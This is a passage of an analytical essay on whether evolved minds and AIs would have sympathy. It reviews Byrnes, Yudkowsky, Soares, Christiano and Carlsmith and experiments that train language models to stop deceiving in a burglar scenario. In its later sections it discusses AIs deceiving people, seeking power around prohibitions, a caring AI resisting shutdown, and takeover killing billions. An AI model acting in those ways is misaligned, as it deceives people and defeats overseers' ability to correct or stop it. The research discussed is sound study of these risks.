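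Byrnes calls the specific circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best," and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus its parts might be. If he is broadly right, Yudkowsky was right that we use our own feelings to represent other people's, and that we can turn sympathy off for enemies. But the step from empathy to sympathy would have been longer than Yudkowsky suggested, because it required a way to detect other people, a way to protect the predictor from correction, and a circuit that turns the result into reward.

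### Building sympathy into machines

Designers can also give a machine concern for others directly. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated concern from prediction in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. Each agent gave its partner's points a weight of λ and its own a weight of 1 − λ. If *p* is the predicted chance that the partner will cooperate, the advantage of cooperating in a single round is

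$$5\lambda - p - 1$$

When λ is zero, this is negative for every value of *p*, so an agent that considers one round at a time will defect however well it predicts its partner. In the simulations, pairs of agents that learned to model each other but had λ = 0 almost never cooperated, whereas in pairs with the same ability and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds. But when a λ = 0.6 agent met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and earned about five points less per round. Its concern was fixed, and it had nothing like Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting to turn that concern off.

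*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that evaluates other people's situations using what it has learned about its own. The idea comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent moves around a small grid and gets a reward for reaching a goal quickly, but none for rescuing anyone. If it enters a vat, it is stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from its own experience that being in a vat is bad.

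The agent learns several sets of value estimates, each based on randomly generated rewards, so that they don't depend on its particular task. It then applies these estimates to the other person's position, and gets an extra reward for actions that improve it:

$$\text{extra reward} = \text{average over all } i \text{ of } \bigl(Q_i(x, a) - Q_i(x, \text{wait})\bigr)$$

Here each *Qᵢ* is one set of value estimates, *x* is the other person's situation, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and "wait" means doing nothing. In one layout that required a detour, an agent without extra rewards never rescued the person, while an agent with this reward and a penalty for needless damage rescued them 99.8% of the time. The value estimates came from the agent's own experience, as in Millidge's account. But the agent acted on them because the researchers had added a reward for doing so, much as evolution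 would have in Byrnes's account. The test was also very simple, with a fully visible grid and a person who never moved.

Self-other overlap training tries to create the spillover. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave language models a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. Bob asks which room it is in, and a model that points him to the room with a cheap object counts as deceptive. The researchers trained each model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was recommending a room to itself or to Bob. They adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts. The table shows how often each model gave the deceptive answer. "Treasure Hunt" is a different story, not used in training, and all three models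 deceived in "Treasure Hunt" almost every time before they were trained.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure Hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The effect was large. It carried over to the new story in the two bigger models, but the smallest hardly improved there. The exact rates seem to depend on the details of the test. In the abstract of a workshop version of the paper, the rates for Mistral 7B are 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

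These experiments measured honesty, not sympathy. Bob and the model have the same object as their goal, so a model that answers Bob as it would answer itself will tell him the truth. It might do this without caring what happens to Bob, and the same habit could go wrong if Bob had a different goal.

Byrnes makes a similar objection. If you ask an AI for a sandwich, it should make one for you and not for itself, so a useful AI has to distinguish your wants from its own. Once it can do that, it can also learn to treat them differently. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that their models could still tell themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always identified where Bob thought it was, and the third was right 95.2% of the time. So the training left the distinction largely intact. That answers the worry about usefulness, but a model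 might still learn to exploit the distinction later.

A second experiment bears on that possibility. One simulated agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and was rewarded for luring another agent to the wrong one. The researchers added overlap training for 10,000 episodes while still rewarding the deception, and the agent came to behave much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. Overlap can therefore persist despite a reward for deception while the training that produces it continues. The experiment did not test whether the deception would return if the overlap training stopped and the reward for deception remained. Byrnes would expect the agent to unlearn the overlap in that situation.

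## Whether other minds would have sympathy, and whether a safe AI needs it

The orthogonality thesis supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that a highly intelligent agent can be indifferent to others' pain. But it leaves open how often evolution or AI training would produce a sympathetic one. Even if many kinds of minds are possible, a particular process could produce the same kind nearly every time.

### Soares's case against natural niceness

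Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up this open question in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), in response to people who hoped that training would make AIs kind. They thought an AI that develops among other agents, and does better when it treats them well, might come to care about them as our ancestors did. Human evolution partly supports this hope. Sociopaths haven't taken over the population, because people can often tell when a partner doesn't really care about them, and uncaring partners do worse.

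One of Soares's four reasons for doubt is that other traits could serve the same purpose as kindness. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to form alliances, but an agent could also win allies through a long record of honesty, by letting them inspect its thinking, or by merging with them completely. Computer programs might be able to do the last two, which humans can hardly do.

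He also argues that human kindness depends on many details, such as how far we adopt another person's goals, how long our patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating we notice. A very different mind would probably differ in these details. We know that power corrupts people, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would know to guard against it.

Soares's third reason is closest to the 2009 essay. Humans probably model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone's pain easily triggers pain of their own. In an AI, several unrelated parts might serve the functions that pain serves in us, and the AI's model of a suffering human might connect to none of them. Soares offers this only as an example of how the same training could affect another architecture differently. That caution is wise, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the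 same internal features for its own character's emotions and for a user's. But sharing these features doesn't by itself mean that the model is moved to help.

Finally, reflection might remove whatever kindness training had produced. Suppose an AI notices that it is nice only to people in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or to no one. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents, starts to have a small doubt about it, and stops after thinking it over. The example supports his claim that reflection can turn a small difference into a large one, but reflection made this person kinder, so the example gives no reason to expect a change for the worse.

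The other reasons have a similar limitation. They show that kindness depends on many details, but something that depends on many details can still be common, as rain is.

### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, made a related objection to Soares in 2023. By "kindness" he meant caring about what existing weaker agents want, which doesn't require feeling their pain. He was interested in tiny amounts of it. He thought humans would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures, while Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth.

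Sunlight gives a sense of how far such fractions go. If *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million, the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

An AI that captured all the Sun's energy could therefore leave the Earth its usual light by giving up less than a billionth of the total. A trillionth would provide only about 0.2% of that light. Christiano similarly thought that at a trillionth, an AI might merely store people's brain states and run them later, but at a billionth he didn't think humans had to die at all.

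Part of his argument is that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a million preferences, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one kind preference is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

If either all of the preferences qualify or none do, however, the probability remains one in a million. Nobody knows how independent an AI's preferences would be, or how likely each one is to qualify.

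Christiano also drew the opposite conclusion from the contingency of human kindness. Yudkowsky had listed roughly ten features that helped make humans kind, including our need to trade favors and our use of empathy to predict people. Christiano replied that if so many separate features push a mind toward kindness, other minds will probably have some features that do the same. He added that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, even if the species was not kind itself. Asking whether an AI would like art is different, because only a species that liked art would ask. Humans are therefore a fair sample for judging how common kindness is, though they are only one case.

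He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while we were still fairly dumb, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it.

Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. His main objection was that there are many ways to satisfy a weak agent's preferences, and that most would turn out badly. For instance, an AI might grant people's wishes within a small budget, and only the most careful people would use them without ruining themselves. He doubted that even humans had the trait Christiano described. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted.

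Christiano answered that when normal people try to help someone and find that the help is unwelcome, they try something else. He added that they don't need a complete theory of what that person would want on reflection to avoid killing them. Soares shifted somewhat, granting that the argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep humans alive and warp them to suit itself.

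One reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty or a desire for arbitrary power. Christiano accepted that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want, but he disputed the idea that it wouldn't care at all. His argument makes it less certain that an AI would kill people out of indifference, but it doesn't make a good future likely. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

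### Minds trained on human writing

Language models begin by learning to predict what people write, so they are not random draws from the space of possible minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much this matters in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He points out that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models acquire concepts like honesty and harmlessness early on, so later training can attach motives to them. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks having the concept so early makes caring more likely.

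He also complains that many people worried about AI treat a chatbot's bizarre behavior as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easier. He adds that when models did misbehave in tests, they mostly pursued goals that people could recognize, such as finishing the task.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training on human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but that "this doesn't help much." They compare an AI reaching the target to monkeys typing the works of Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typos would improve the monkeys' chances astronomically but still leave them hopeless. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because it assumes that training on human writing leaves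 a model very far from the target, which Carlsmith doubts.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, which updates the 2009 essay, gives more of an argument. A person can guess how someone else's stubbed toe feels by imagining stubbing their own. An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn about humans from scratch, as something unlike itself. Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all human beings played a real part in ending most slavery, and that a mind with a different makeup would have reacted differently to the same history. That is why they don't expect "raising the AI like a child" to work.

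They aren't sure how common kindness would be even among evolved aliens. A species that was good at mathematics before it began living in large groups might have evolved an instinct for exact degrees of kinship, favoring a relative who shares 50% of its genes over one who shares 12.5%, and never developed general goodwill. They would be "only saddened, not shocked" to learn that just 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. But they think such concern is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems.

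The point about toes explains why an AI would have to learn about people in a different way from us, but it explains less about what the AI will want once it has learned. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the difference between an AI's situation in training and its situation once it has great power. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Even an AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. It might also edit humans to suit its taste, much as humans who love nature might still get rid of child-killing mosquitoes.

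Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI's motives could well be strange. They disagree about how much strangeness people can survive, which depends partly on what people ask the AI to do.

### What a future without sympathy would be worth

On 29 January 2009, ten days after the essay on sympathy, Yudkowsky posted *Value is Fragile*, which explains why he thought small omissions could be disastrous. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards we use to revise them.

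This goes further than complexity of value. A photograph is complex, but you can lose one pixel in a hundred and still recognize the face. A password is simple, but one wrong character makes it useless. In a simplified form, the difference is between adding and multiplying:

$$V = v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_n$$

Yudkowsky claims that more than one part of human value acts like a factor in a product, so losing any one of these parts reduces the total to zero. He doesn't think every part is like this. If the parts were added together instead, losing one would remove only what it contributed.

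Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that lack one of our values. A mind with all our values except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of helping a friend, but didn't care whether the friend existed, would live in a pleasant delusion. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Sympathy isn't among the examples. The claim that losing it would remove most of a future's value comes from the post on boredom and needs its own defense.

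Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, objected that octopuses' lives matter less to us than human lives but more than tiny paperclips. He argued that natural selection will tend to reinvent animals that feel pleasure and pain, and that what such animals would want on reflection is not a random goal. A civilization that grew from octopuses would therefore probably be worth something, even though it inherited nothing from human morality. Anyone who denies this has to explain where in our own ancestry value begins, and whether chimpanzees and *Homo erectus* count. And if evolved animals aren't as worthless as paperclips, some kinds of AI might not be either.

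A commenter called gjm agreed, and distinguished two possible reasons to value such a future. We might care about the octopuses' welfare, or we might share some of their values. Another reader thought that a future shaped by octopuses would be worth almost nothing, because people should value a future according to how closely it matches their current values. This reader considered other animals close to paperclips in moral worth. gjm replied with a thought experiment in which humans are going to die out and a switch decides whether a civilization of intelligent octopuses follows or nothing does. gjm would pay something to choose the octopuses.

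Most people would probably choose the octopuses too, which is enough to refute the sweeping version of the 2009 claim. This preference also suggests that sympathy adds a great deal to a civilization's value, but that a civilization without it can still be worth something. Octopuses live mostly alone, and one can imagine their descendants feeling nothing for each other. Their civilization would lack friendship and much else that we love, but its members could still enjoy food, puzzles and art.

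Yudkowsky and Soares now write, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, that they care about the welfare of minds in general, even minds whose values are nothing like ours. That fits gjm's position better than the idea that only humanity's heirs count. But it does little to reassure them about AI, because they doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious and don't expect it to fill the universe with flourishing conscious minds. Davis's argument relies on evolution producing creatures that feel, and it's much less clear that AI training produces them.

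They also put less weight than before on the near miss in which an AI lacks a single value. They say that engineers who could give an AI every value except a love of novelty would almost surely be able to stop it before they finished. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that current technology is not good enough to come that close.

### Cooperation without friendship

Creatures without sympathy could still be decent neighbors for a time. *Sympathetic Minds* allows that they might trade, keep treaties for fear of reprisal, and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

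Fear of reprisal is enough when the game continues. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each side 3 points per round and mutual betrayal 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and its victim nothing. After each round there is a probability *δ* of another, and a betrayed partner never cooperates again. A purely selfish player does at least as well by cooperating when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

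which works out to *δ* ≥ 1/2. So if another round is at least as likely as not, neither side needs to care about the other.

In the comments, Yudkowsky went further, saying that even paperclip maximizers might cooperate in a game played only once if each believes the other can predict its decision. With the same payoffs, let *q* be the chance that your partner predicts you correctly, and suppose it cooperates only if it expects you to. Cooperating then gives you 3*q* points on average, and betraying gives 5(1 − *q*) + *q*. Cooperating therefore has the higher average when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Some decision theorists would betray anyway, because your partner has already made its prediction and your choice can't change it.

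Readers disagreed about whether anyone should rely on such an agent. One argued that a maximizer will always be waiting for the day it can overpower you, and recommended opening fire instead of greeting it. Another replied that a maximizer too weak to overpower humans would work with them, and would be at least as useful as a human trading partner. Both could be right at different times, because under the calculation above, a maximizer has reason to cooperate only while its partner can retaliate. Yudkowsky did think that unsympathetic aliens might evolve an instinct to keep their promises, which could make them steadier partners than a maximizer, though they still wouldn't like each other or us.

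Trade protects people while they have something to offer or some way to retaliate. Christiano was asking what would happen to them once they had neither. At that point, even a little real concern for them in a very powerful AI would matter a great deal.

### Whether the AI itself should feel sympathy

One reader of the 2009 essay suggested building an AI that could be happy only if people were happy. The reader wondered whether it should sympathize with humans, with all sentient beings, or with anything that has goals, including a chess program that gets "really really sad" when it loses. Defining sympathy requires a rule for who receives it, and that rule may be as complicated as the rest of our values.

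Yudkowsky replied that the Friendly AI he had in mind would not feel sympathy for humans. It would pursue their coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly, and were more the people they wished to be. He added that "you just write a utility function and be done with it" if the AI is meant to be a nonsentient tool and not a future citizen.

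That last remark looks wrong today, because developers train a modern AI and then try to find out what goals it has, rather than writing the goals themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that with current methods, even the modest aim of building a machine that robustly does what we mean is a "pipe dream".

But the reply separates three questions. The first is whether the people of the future should have sympathy. On Yudkowsky's view of what makes life worth living, they should, and the octopus example suggests at most that a future without it would still be worth something. The second is whether an AI's goals should protect sympathy, which depends on how much the AI gets to decide. If it shapes the whole future, its goals have to leave room for sympathy, either by naming it or by deferring to what people would want. The third is whether the AI should feel sympathy itself, and nothing in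 the first two answers requires it to.

Carlsmith's essay offers another way to avoid that requirement. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values could ruin the future if it optimized for them hard enough, but he doesn't think anyone should build an AI to run the future. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, even if their motives are odd in other respects. To explain why this might be easier, he compares recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognizing one, but the error is likely to show in the most catlike image. Similarly, an AI might have learned "schmonesty," a concept that differs from honesty in a few strange cases, and still refuse to lie its way to power. He says he has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable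 argument that a small error in an AI's motives would make it go rogue.

This plan has serious problems. An AI with a long-term goal may look for a way around each prohibition, and find a route to power that involves no lies. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a willingness to be corrected conflicts with an AI's ability to pursue its goals, and will be hard to maintain as that ability grows. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain a mind smarter than ours.

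Sympathy wouldn't solve these problems, and might add to them. An AI that cared deeply about people would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't help them afterwards. Carlsmith argues more generally that even an AI with perfect long-term values would have an incentive to take over. Human sympathy also has the side effects that Byrnes describes, such as the temptation to look away from suffering. In his reply, Yudkowsky called human sympathy one way of being friendly, but "not the only way or even the most reliable way." He wrote that sympathy would work in a powerful AI only if it were exactly the right kind, directed at people whose minds work very differently from the AI's own.
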